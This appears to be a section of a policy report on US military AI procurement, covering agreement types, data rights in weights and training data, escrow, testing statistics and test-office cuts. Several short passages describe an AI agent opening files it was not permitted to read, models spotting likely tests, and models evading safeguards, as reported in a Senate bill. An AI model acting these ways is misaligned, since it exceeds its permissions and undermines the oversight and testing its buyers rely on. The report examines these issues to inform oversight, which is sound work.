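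Tillipman is mainly concerned with vendors that try to hold the government to limits on use, as in the Anthropic dispute. Her point about delay applies less to the buyer, which can refuse a delivery or withhold a milestone payment on the day a test fails. The buyer loses much of that advantage once it has accepted and paid for a system, and a refund cannot undo the harm to passengers if recognition software later mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. A buyer should therefore tie as much of the payment as it can to evidence it receives before acceptance.

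She adds in the Washington Technology article that the government's own failure may be more serious. Buying quickly on commercial terms makes it hard for the government to get audit rights and transparency, and remedies are of little use if it can't find out whether the vendor has broken a promise.

### Disputes outside the FAR

The Contract Disputes Act covers procurement contracts, which by definition do not include other transaction agreements. The Department of Defense tells its officials that these agreements therefore have no statutory process for resolving disagreements over terms or performance. The parties can write their own process, with deadlines, escalation to senior managers, and mediation.

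Without such a clause, the company's position is uncertain. It can try suing in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, an older law on money claims against the government, but it must identify a source of law that entitles it to money. McDowell describes companies that cannot do this as being in a "jurisdictional black hole." She wants Congress to require every agreement to include a clause giving the court jurisdiction. New technology firms are the least likely to know to ask for one.

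One case shows that a court may hear a company's claim, but that resolving it can take years. Spectre Corporation sued NASA in August 2016 over a licence and an agreement of this type. In June 2017 the court held for the first time that damages were available for breach of such an agreement and let the $47 million claim proceed, as Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction over OTA Claim* (2017) reported. Spectre lost in August 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs Procurement Contracts* (2025), and the parties agreed to drop the appeal that December. The case involved NASA's authority, so it only suggests how judges might treat a military agreement.

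The government also gives up some protection when it uses an other transaction agreement instead of a procurement contract. In 1963 a court considered a $32.9 million Army construction contract that lacked the usual clause allowing the government to end it for convenience. Procurement regulations required the clause, so the court treated it as part of the contract and refused to award the builder the profits it had expected to make. Courts still read important mandatory clauses into federal procurement contracts. McDowell would like them to do the same for other transaction agreements, but most terms in those agreements are not mandatory. If an official forgets to include a right to terminate, a power to order changes or a duty for the contractor to keep working during a dispute, the government may not have that protection.

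The official can instead negotiate remedies that suit the project. The Department of Defense suggests that if an agreement ends early, the government might recover its investment or receive the software and technical data created by then. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) lists the False Claims Act among the statutes that cover other transaction agreements, so a company that collected a payment by knowingly reporting fog tests it never ran could face a fraud case. If the military moves from the prototype to a FAR production contract, the Contract Disputes Act applies to that contract.

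### The case for flexible agreements

Supporters of other transaction agreements reply that formal remedies are of little use if the best companies refuse to sign. Bowne (2023), a US military lawyer, makes this argument in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* with evidence from AI companies. For his doctoral thesis, he invited 370 American AI firms to take a survey, and 111 completed it. He then interviewed 15 of the respondents, mostly chief executives and other senior officers.

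About 76 per cent of the firms had a positive view of the Pentagon as a customer, but 87 per cent disagreed that competing for and performing its contracts was simple. About 70 per cent preferred the commercial contracting process. About 96 per cent rated it very or extremely important to discuss the problem and possible solutions with the customer before the award, 94 per cent said the same about contact with the end user during the work, and about 84 per cent about being able to revise the product as they went along.

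Bowne argues that other transaction agreements fit these preferences better. A FAR competition usually starts from detailed specifications and restricts contact with bidders at certain stages, while an other transaction agreement can start from a problem and allow discussion throughout. Early discussion helps oversight as well as recruitment. For example, having a drone operator tell the contractor in the first month that fog is common may do more good than enforcing a penalty clause in the eighteenth month.

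The study provides weaker evidence that firms would stay away without flexible agreements. Bowne asked firms whether they would choose a FAR contract over an other transaction agreement. About 39 per cent disagreed, 14 per cent agreed and 47 per cent were neutral, but he left the question out of his analysis because many respondents knew too little about the two types. His case therefore depends on matching the firms' general preferences to features of the law. The respondents were volunteers, and only about 23 per cent had never performed a defence contract, so the sample provides the least evidence about newcomers, the firms that the Pentagon most wants to attract. However, two of the 15 interviewees said that their companies had given up on defence work rather than hire specialists in defence contracts.

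The interviews also show a limit to follow-on production as an incentive. Start-up executives were wary of small awards that came with a promise of larger orders later, and one blamed the Pentagon for the failure of companies that had depended on such awards. A company that no longer expects a production award will value the prototype contract only for what it pays.

Firms' wish to negotiate can also work against the buyer. About 83 per cent of the firms rated negotiating intellectual property rights as very or extremely important, and a company with many other customers can use a flexible agreement to keep its data and methods to itself. The Pentagon signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies in 2025, more than two years after the thesis appeared. Those deals show that such companies will accept this kind of agreement, but not whether they would have refused a FAR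 contract.

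## Rights to data, models and documentation

Suppose the Army's vehicle-recognition software passes its tests, but two years later an enemy repaints its vehicles and the software starts missing them. The Army might want its own engineers to find the fault, another company to repair the model, or a different model. Its options depend on which files it received and on its data rights, meaning its licence to use, change, inspect or share a contractor's technical data and software. The Army may have no choice but to return to the original vendor, even if that vendor has fully met its contract.

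### What a buyer would need

| Material | What it lets the buyer do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Find conditions the model has rarely seen; train a replacement |
| Test data | Repeat the vendor's tests and run them on a rival's model |
| Weights | Run the model without the vendor and train it further |
| Source code | Repair the software around the model and adapt it to other equipment |
| Training configuration (settings, order of steps, starting model) | Retrain the model in roughly the same way |
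| Evaluation results | See where the model is known to be weak |
| Logs from use | Reconstruct what the system did before a failure |
| Interface specifications | Connect another company's model in its place |

Repairing a model requires most of the items on this list. An engineer who has the weights but not the original training data can train the model to recognise the new paint scheme, but may not notice that it has become worse at recognising vehicles in snow. Replacing the model requires fewer items, since the Army would need the interface specifications, a good set of labelled images and a test set, but not the old weights.

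Armed forces have had trouble obtaining technical data for aircraft. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's April 2026 article for Business Law Today, quotes a 2006 GAO report on weapons for which the military had failed to secure this data. The Air Force wanted government depots to be able to maintain its C-17 transport planes, but some suppliers declined to hand over the data. GAO advised settling rights to technical data early.

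The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) audited four Air Force weapon programmes and found that three could not show how they had worked out what data they needed. One of the four also did not consistently include its planned licence rights in its contract. The audit did not look at AI specifically, but AI adds unfamiliar items, such as model weights and training configurations, to the data a programme may need.

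### Rights depend on who paid

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* contains the interim US defence rules that took effect on 1 February 2026. ("Department of War" is the administration's second name for the Department of Defense.) *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow, and the Defense Acquisition Regulations System lists a February letter asking industry to help shape it.

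Under these rules, the government's rights in software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights, which means it can use, change and publish the software for any purpose, or let anyone else do so.

If the government and the company both paid to develop the software, the government gets government purpose rights. It can use the software freely within the government and give it to another contractor for government work, including a competition to replace the original company. It cannot let that contractor sell the software commercially. These limits normally last five years from the signing of the contract, though the parties can negotiate a different period. After that, the government's rights become unlimited.

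If the company paid for all of the software's development, the government gets only restricted rights in it. Unless the contract allows more, the government can run a program on one computer at a time, make backups and modify the program for its own use. It can show the program to outside contractors only for a few purposes, such as fixing faults. A similar category, limited rights, covers privately funded technical data, such as engineering drawings.

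When the government buys commercial software, it generally takes the licence that the company offers the public. The definition of "commercial" is broad, and includes software that a company has merely offered for sale to the public and software that would need only minor modification for the military. Courtney notes that commercial licences can confine a model to one programme, group of users or computing environment, so if the Navy has paid for a model, it may be unable to pass it to the Army.

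The government gets unlimited rights in some material even when a company developed a non-commercial product with its own money. This includes test data, if the contract makes testing part of the work, and "form, fit, and function" data, which describe a component from the outside in enough detail for someone to supply an interchangeable one. It also includes data needed to install, operate and maintain a product and to train people to use it. Trope points out that this last group does not usually extend to upgrades, so it would be a weak basis for retraining a model.

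The rules' definitions do not mention model weights. "Computer software" includes material that would let someone recreate a program, which could cover weights, but it excludes databases. The distinction may affect how well a commercial licence protects a vendor. Law360's *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights* warns companies that datasets do not count as software, so commercial terms protect them less well.

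Other transaction agreements, including those for frontier models, leave these rights to negotiation, with the funding categories as only a starting point.

### A fine-tuned model, part by part

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Army signs a $4 million fixed-price procurement contract with a company that already sells an image-recognition model. The company will fine-tune the model on 200,000 drone images that the Army supplies. Officials should trace the funding for each of the smallest parts of the software that they can practicably separate, so different parts of one product can come with different rights.

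| Part | Who paid | Army's probable rights |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Company | Company's commercial licence |
| Drone images | Army | The Army already holds them |
| Labels the company adds to the images | Army | Unlimited |
| Company's existing training software | Company | Commercial licence or restricted rights, if the company delivers it at all |
| New code written for the project | Army | Unlimited |
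| Results of tests the contract requires | Army | Unlimited |
| Fine-tuned weights | Both, in a sense | Depends on the method |

The last row is the hardest case. Engineers can fine-tune a model by training a small additional file, often called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. The adapter is a separate part and the Army paid for all of it, so it has a good claim to unlimited rights in the adapter. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained to fit, and the commercial licence may forbid the Army from giving that model to another company.

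If engineers adjust all of a model's original weights, nobody can divide the resulting file into privately and publicly funded parts. The Army could argue that both sides funded the new weights, which would give it government purpose rights. The company could reply that it has made a minor modification to a commercial product, so its ordinary licence still applies. The definitions allow both arguments, so the Army would benefit from negotiating a specific licence before the work starts.

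If a company spends $5 million on a $4 million fixed-price contract, the extra million does not strengthen its claim to data rights, because overruns on such contracts do not count when the funding is classified.

The labelled images may be the most valuable thing the Army gets from the contract, because it can give them to a second company to fine-tune a different model. But unlimited rights are of little use if the files stay on the contractor's servers, so the contract has to list the labels, adapter, code and training logs as deliverables. If officials forget something, a deferred ordering clause can let them request it until three years after they accept the work. The clause covers only what the contractor generated under the contract, so it excludes records of how the contractor trained the original model.

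### The Pentagon's strategy for AI programmes

In August 2025 the Pentagon published a 15-page AI supplement to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). Trope quotes the supplement at length. It tells officials to plan their data rights around what a programme will need over its life. Those needs may include maintaining a system without the contractor's help, retraining its model on new data, letting other companies modify it, and moving it to other platforms. If a programme will retrain or transfer a model, its strategy should address how the government will secure rights to the training data, weights and supporting documents. Officials should also explain to vendors why they want these rights.

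The supplement is part of a wider change in Department of Defense policy on contractors' data. The department's *Intellectual Property Cadre*, which coordinates this policy, lists a new manual on the subject, the first update since 1993. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* tells contractors to expect the Pentagon to seek greater rights to data and more deliveries of it.

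Trope considers the supplement careful and balanced, but he finds that the passages he examines do not settle who will control retraining, which the supplement mentions nine times by his count. It could be the vendor, the Pentagon or a competitor of the vendor. The supplement also links possession of the weights to the ability to "modify the model's behavior". A vendor might agree to supply a model for aerial reconnaissance that the Pentagon later retrains to select targets for an armed drone. Trope expects many developers to decline to bid if they must let the Pentagon retrain their models without restriction.

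He argues that the strategy became "conflicted" in early 2026, when the Pentagon ordered "any lawful use" terms for its AI contracts and then penalised Anthropic for insisting on limits. A vendor reading the supplement after that could see a request for retraining rights as a way to get around restrictions it had negotiated.

His concern is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies will behave, made by a lawyer writing for their counsel. His main historical example is Google, which chose not to seek further work on Maven, but its employees had objected to helping with war, not to the Pentagon's data rights. A contract could also close the gap he identifies by stating who may retrain the model, on what data and for which missions.

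### A bill of materials for AI

Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, wants every military AI model to come with a bill of materials, a list of components like those software companies already produce for their programs. A congressional statement accompanying the 2026 defence authorisation act said the Pentagon's policies on software bills of materials should also apply to AI where feasible.

His version has seven parts. The first two are a model card and a data card. The third records how the vendor trained the model, including the settings and intermediate versions. The fourth names any existing models built into the system, with their origins and licences, and the fifth lists the software the system depends on. The sixth reports the results of attacks by security testers, and the seventh sets out the government's rights in each component.

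An Army office that receives a model from the Navy could then quickly check whether it is allowed to use the model. The fourth part might show, for instance, that a contractor had started from a free public model whose licence forbids commercial use. Courtney says such restrictions are common and can be incompatible with government deployment.

A bill of materials helps the Army inspect a product much more than repair it. It shows that the product contains a model and where the model came from, but it doesn't give the Army the weights or permission to change them. An integrator that rents a model still depends on the vendor for the training record.

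Courtney would add a standard clause to all future AI contracts, giving every part of the department government purpose rights to use, modify, test and redeploy what it buys. This would be hard to reconcile with the current rules, which bar officials buying non-commercial software from requiring a company to give up more rights in privately funded work than the standard licence does in order to win a contract. Courtney accepts that his proposals would cause friction with some vendors and leave fewer competing for contracts, and he gives no estimate of their cost.

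### Replacing a model without opening it

With modular interfaces, the buyer controls the connections between the parts of a system, while vendors can keep each part's internal design private. In the drone example, the camera software would send each image to the recognition model in an agreed format, and the model would return a vehicle type, a position and a confidence score. If the Army holds the specification for that exchange, another company can build a model that accepts the same input and produces the same kind of output.

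A January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War, which Courtney quotes, directs programme managers to enforce this approach. Contractors must expose their interfaces and document them well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. The data-rights rules are similar. Before negotiating for more rights in privately funded technical data, officials should consider whether form, fit and function data would let them obtain an equivalent component.

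*Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, ITEA Journal, 2026) describes tools that make it easier to replace a vendor. Containers package software with everything it needs to run on different companies' computers. ONNX is an open file format that lets a model built with one company's tools run on another's. The paper also proposes splitting large projects into smaller contracts with published interfaces between them.

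Their paper reviews policy and earlier research, adds three short case accounts, and concludes that the military can avoid depending on one vendor without losing effectiveness. The most detailed account describes experiments by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office that combined data from more than 50 sources and, according to the paper, kept systems available over 99.5 per cent of the time across several vendors' platforms. The other two cover the Army's use of several cloud providers and the Navy's practice of paying for outcomes. The paper provides no underlying data for these reported successes, and none of the accounts describes the military replacing one vendor's AI model with another's. They are therefore better evidence for portable data and cloud services than for interchangeable models.

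Two models can also follow the same specification and behave differently. When they report 90 per cent confidence, one may be right nine times in ten and the other only seven. An operator used to the first would trust the second too much, so the Army would have to test the replacement and probably adjust the display and operator training. When a vendor runs a frontier model as a service, the buyer has no model file to convert to an open format and can only send its requests to a different service.

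Bright and colleagues go further in their sample contract language. Vendors could keep the technology they bring to a contract, but the government would get unlimited rights to models "trained using Government-furnished data", including source code and weights. Read literally, that would cover the fine-tuned model in the Army's $4 million contract, along with everything in it that the company had developed earlier, and a vendor would be unlikely to accept those terms.

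### Why vendors refuse

Weights and training methods are an AI company's main assets. Trope compares them to "crown jewels", which developers protect by keeping the model secret and denying customers access to its internals. Someone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. Government purpose rights add to the risk because they would let the Pentagon give the model to a competitor for military work. A frontier vendor would be taking this risk with the same product it sells to civilian customers.

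Some evidence suggests that companies take data rights seriously. Most of the AI firms in Bowne's survey cared a great deal about negotiating intellectual property rights, and GSA stopped asking for source code and weights because industry objected. This evidence doesn't show how many companies would refuse military work over data rights, or whether those that stayed would be worse.

Data rights can also discourage a vendor from adapting its product. Law360 notes that the Pentagon can push for greater rights to a commercial dataset if a company modifies it while performing a contract. A company that fears this may leave its dataset as it is, even if adding military images would make the model safer. The Pentagon's ability to seek greater rights would then reduce its influence over how the model is trained.

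The vendors have a much stronger case for withholding the original weights than for withholding labels, test results and logs that the government paid for. Withholding these records protects little of a company's earlier investment, and the Army would need them to bring in a competitor.

### Escrow, inspection and audit

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its weights, code and training configuration with an independent company. That company releases them to the buyer only if a specified event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or its decision to stop supporting the product. Until then, the vendor keeps its secrets. The deposit goes out of date with each update, so the buyer should require a new deposit each time and pay someone to check that the system can be rebuilt from it. The buyer would also need enough computers and engineers to run the system. Few vendors would let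 a disagreement over permitted use trigger a release, so escrow protects the buyer less in such a dispute than when a vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product.

Supervised inspection lets the buyer's experts examine a model while the vendor keeps control of it. Trope says a buyer that rents a model needs a contract allowing a remote connection or a visit to the site that houses it if the buyer wants direct access. The Pentagon's rules already provide something similar for non-commercial software that a vendor has delivered. The government can show privately funded software to an outside firm that helps it oversee the programme, if that firm has no ties to the main contractor or its direct competitors and is bound to secrecy. The firm may not reverse-engineer the software. This works well for source code, which an expert can read. Reading a model's billions of weights reveals very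 little, so inspectors need to run the model on inputs of their choice and see the training records.

An audit right gives access to a company's records instead of its model. The Army could use one to check whether a company ran the fog tests it reported, or whether it used the Army's images to improve products for other customers. The contract has to specify which records the company must keep, for how long, and how soon it must produce them on request.

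The data-rights rules provide for a narrower audit of who paid for the work. Before the award, companies must list the restrictions they claim, and they must keep records to justify them. The contracting officer can ask for those records and challenge a claim for up to six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later. This check is weakest for ready-made AI, because officials must presume that the company paid for all the development of a commercial product and need specific evidence to argue otherwise.

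Buyers can also ask bidders to price access. When the military buys non-commercial software, officials must, where practicable, have bidders price each item of data or software separately, and they may consider how a bidder's restrictions would affect the government. The Army could ask for separate prices for the model's weights, an escrow deposit and a yearly inspection, then decide which are worth buying. A vendor that withheld its weights could still win, but it would have to beat a competitor that offered more access.

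## Testing by the buyer

A buyer that cannot get a model's weights or training records can still test how well the model works. It usually has some power to insist on testing, because it can refuse a product that fails. But a buyer can pay for thousands of trials and still learn little about how the system will behave in a war.

### Vendor, developmental and operational tests

Military equipment usually goes through three stages of test and evaluation. The vendor tests its product while building it, and the armed service then runs developmental tests and, later, operational ones. According to Toh and Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), developmental tests let a service find design flaws early enough to fix them, while operational tests establish whether a weapon performs as intended in combat.

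For example, the vendor of the Army's software for recognising vehicles from a drone tests it on images that the vendor collected, and reports that it finds 96 per cent of the vehicles. This result isn't independent of the vendor. The Army can make it more reliable by specifying the test, sending an observer or demanding the raw logs, but the vendor still knows the images and has an incentive to choose ones on which its model performs well.

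Independence in developmental tests depends mainly on using data the vendor has not seen. Army engineers film their own vehicles and keep the footage from the vendor, as the Pentagon's testing manual requires. The engineers themselves may be less independent, because they often work closely with the office that manages the programme, and its managers want the product to succeed.

Operational tests need independent people as well as independent data. The testers should not answer to the programme's managers, and the operators should be ordinary soldiers who had no part in developing the software. These tests can measure how well the soldier and the software perform together. An operator who has seen a hundred correct alerts may approve the next one without checking it, so a fairly accurate model could still lead a unit to attack the wrong vehicle.

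The US armed services have their own test teams. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sets policy for them and oversees testing of major programmes. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which had failed its tests. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so a programme manager cannot easily hide a bad result.

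### What a tester can learn through an interface

A tester can learn a good deal about a model without the vendor disclosing anything about it. The tester needs only an interface, meaning a way to send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. The Army can send the recognition model a thousand of its own images and measure how many vehicles it misses, how long it takes, and how often it is right when it reports 90 per cent confidence. It can also add artificial fog to a clear image and see whether the answer changes. With a language model, it can ask the same question in ten wordings, or try to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

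A model's outputs alone rarely show whether its training data included the test material. A model that has memorised the answers will do better in the test than in the field. The Army can largely avoid this problem by testing with footage that has never left its own computers. If it uses a published test, it may need to search the training data to rule out memorisation. It could also use the training data to choose which conditions to concentrate on in testing.

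A buyer that has the model's weights can confirm that the version it fields is the version it tested. When the vendor runs the model as a service, testers see the combined effect of the model and the vendor's filters, and the vendor could change either one after the test. Security testers with the weights can also calculate which small changes to an image will cause the largest errors, whereas testers with only an interface must find them by trial and error.

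Logs matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent might produce a good supply plan after opening files it had no permission to read, and a tester who saw only the plan would mark the task as a success.

Vendors run their own tests and have many civilian users, so they also learn about faults that a military tester might never encounter. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal to make large AI contractors share some of this knowledge. The bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would generally cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without being prompted or behaved in other worrying ways. They would also have to report worrying conduct within seven days of finding it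 material, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. Testers could use these reports to decide what to try, but they would still depend on vendors to disclose the incidents.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the Army wants evidence that the software mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier less than 1 per cent of the time. In each trial, the testers show it a bus. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one trial without a mistake is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the Army chooses *n* so that this chance is no more than 5 per cent:

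(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives 298.07, so the Army needs 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a failure rate one-tenth as high requires about ten times as many trials.

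The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. Software that fails at least 1 per cent of the time would get through 299 trials without a mistake no more than one time in twenty. This does not mean that the software the Army is testing has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the Army knew before the test.

A rule that allows no mistakes can also reject good products. Software with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would have about a one in four chance of failing a 299-trial test. The Army could instead run 473 trials and allow one mistake, which gives the same 95 per cent confidence. The same software would then pass about 92 per cent of the time. More testing therefore protects the vendor as well as the buyer, and a vendor with a good product might be willing to share the cost.

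These figures assume that each trial is, in effect, a random draw from the situations in which the Army will use the software, so they hold only for conditions like those in the test. If all 299 buses were in sunshine, the Army would have no measured failure rate for fog. If 30 of the 299 trials took place in fog and the software got them all right, the Army could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate in fog was below about 9.5 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent in daylight, darkness and fog on each of four kinds of terrain, it would need 12 sets of 299 trials, or 3,588 in all.

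The trials also have to be independent. A video of one bus may contain 299 frames, but if the software recognises the bus in the first frame it will probably recognise it in the others, so the video is closer to one trial than to 299. Simulation can supply thousands of different scenes cheaply, but the result depends on how closely simulated conditions, such as fog, resemble real ones.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the software fails. If it discovers that a certain net over the roof makes a troop carrier look like a bus, it will use that net every time, and the average failure rate from the test will no longer apply. Testers therefore also use red-teaming, in which they attack the system as an enemy would. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but finding none does not establish a failure rate.

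A test result applies to one version of the software, so an update may require new tests. Some recent models also often identify a situation as a likely test, which weakens the conclusions a buyer can draw from their test behavior.

### The March 2026 request for a common test system

Testing every new model by hand would take far too long at this scale. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked companies to propose an automated system. They wanted a "harness" that testers could plug any contractor's AI into, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026, Military Times). The harness would give each model the same tasks and score the results the same way.

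Besides testing accuracy, the requested harness would have to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, and let experts judge the human workload. The comparison could show, for instance, that a model answers well but analysts take longer to check its answers than to do the work themselves. The agencies also wanted automated red-teaming and a way to simulate damaged networks and other operational stress, and they wanted every test to be repeatable.

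DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) adds that the programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT and that the harness must work on classified networks, including computers with no outside connection. The agencies also asked for government-specific benchmarks with "gaming resistance", so that a vendor could not easily raise its score without improving its model. However, the company that builds the harness might also sell AI or have partners that do. The agencies said the harness must give no vendor or design a systematic advantage, but the government would need its own experts to confirm that it met this requirement.

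Companies had until 24 March to respond. The agencies do not appear to have announced an award since then, although they may have made one without publicity.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was comparing models in a much simpler way. Its tests began at the start of March, three days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Officials wanted to know which models 25 of the department's "power users" liked best. Experienced users can quickly tell whether a tool is pleasant and useful, but they are unlikely to notice an error that occurs once in a thousand answers.

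### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put its previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a GAO figure of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. But the breakdown by department in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, then 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. By any of these counts, the office initially lost more than 60 per cent of its civilian staff or posts.

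Hegseth said in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of equipment to troops. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. The order also ended the office's contractor support, at least temporarily.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know well. For about two months after work stopped on a support contract, they also had trouble getting test data.

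These employees warned GAO of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Their warning deserves some caution because they have an interest in the size of their office, but the shorter list and the interrupted access to data do not depend on their opinion.

The office already oversaw few quick programmes. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition lets the services prototype and field equipment without some of the traditional steps. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. In February 2026 its oversight list still included only 15 of roughly 110. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

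The cuts affected weapons of all kinds, but they matter for AI in particular because this office issued the Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems in 2024. Testers are scarce elsewhere too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

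Outsiders can now see less of the test results. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the operational test office had removed its public annual reports from its website. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), Warren and other members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They pointed out that the 2026 defence authorisation act requires him to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and said he had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

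### The dispute over acquisition reform

Toh and Gledhill, of the Brennan Center for Justice and the Stimson Center, see the staffing cuts as part of a wider retreat from checking contractors' claims. In October 2025, while Congress was still debating that year's defence bill, they objected to the effects it would have on testing and price disclosure.

The Senate version would have created an "alternative test and evaluation pathway", with fewer fixed requirements at the start of a programme and more testing by industry. Toh and Gledhill argue that this would blur the distinction between developmental and operational testing. A service that mixed them could find it harder to tell whether a failure was a setback engineers could overcome or a sign that the whole idea did not work. AI makes that judgement especially hard, they say, because contractors often provide little information about how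 they trained their models.

The Pentagon's best evidence on prices is figures for labour, past sales and other costs that the contractor certifies as accurate, complete and current. If the contractor knowingly submitted bad figures, the Pentagon can get the price adjusted. The bill would have raised the contract value at which certification is required from $2 million to $10 million. The largest AI contracts would still exceed that, but products that count as commercial are exempt at any value. The Army's licences for Palantir's Maven software are already exempt for this reason. The Senate also wanted to treat everything sold by "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial, even products they had heavily customised for the military.

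Supporters of the reforms argue that the current process duplicates work and delays equipment troops need. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes the Pentagon as saying the cuts to the test office would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system". The services have their own testers, so a central office can repeat some of their work. On prices, supporters say contractors cannot realistically certify the cost of intangible investments such as software development, and that the demand for data delays contracts.

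Toh and Gledhill reply that companies already track these costs routinely and can charge the government for compliance work. They also cite a 2022 GAO study that found the vast majority of Pentagon contracts do not require certified data. This finding is a good reason to doubt that the requirement slows the whole system, though it could still delay the large contracts it covers.

The reformers have a stronger case about how the Pentagon organises its tests. In December 2025 GAO compared the department's policies with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for major weapons and middle-tier programmes largely lacked these practices, while those for software reflected them somewhat better. The practices matter for AI because a vendor that releases a new model every few months cannot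 wait for one long test at the end.

The Pentagon can test repeatedly and still keep its testers independent. Operational testers could join a project in its first month and still report to someone other than its manager. GAO similarly recommended that both developmental and operational testers contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. However, starting earlier and testing more often would take more testers, so this reform is hard to combine with a much smaller test office.

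Speed also affects testing directly. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* cites Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, as saying that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon spent on its 2025 agreements with four frontier AI companies.

### Getting vendors to act on the results

A test can change a product if the vendor learns the result in time to act on it. A shared benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring method, can reach vendors earliest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon lead such tests instead of relying on vendors or one-off evaluations. If companies know that the military will score models on reading damaged radio transcripts, for example, they can work on that skill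 before they bid.

The Pentagon would have to decide how much of the benchmark to reveal. Vendors could train on the transcripts if it published them all, making the scores much less meaningful, but they would not know what to improve if it published nothing. It could publish a description and a few dozen examples, keep the rest secret, and replace them regularly. The same choice arises after a failed test, when the vendor wants to see the images that its software got wrong.

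Acceptance thresholds set how good a vendor's product has to be. In 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft an agreement worth about $22 billion to develop an augmented-reality headset. Four years later, as Toh and Gledhill recount, auditors found that officials still had not defined the minimum level of user acceptance. A member of Congress said that most soldiers who used the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. By October 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype. The soldiers' complaints were useful evidence, but the Army had no agreed threshold for deciding when they meant the headset had failed.

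A threshold has more influence when several buyers use it. Courtney found that each US service decides for itself how much evidence an AI system needs, including sample sizes and the kinds of attack the system must withstand. If the Air Force approved a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy would not have to look at the results before adapting it for ship turbines. A vendor therefore has to prove much the same thing twice. A common minimum would save some of that work and give vendors one target to design for. Each service could still add tests for its own conditions.

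Buyers can also ask to test each new version before its release, so that the vendor can fix faults before anyone in the military depends on the software. This is hard to arrange for a frontier model, because the vendor sets the release date for all its customers, and a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Courtney found that the services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. An automated harness could shorten the testing, and early access would let it start sooner. If a model still failed, the military could keep using the old version, provided the vendor still offered it.

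## Updates and monitoring after delivery

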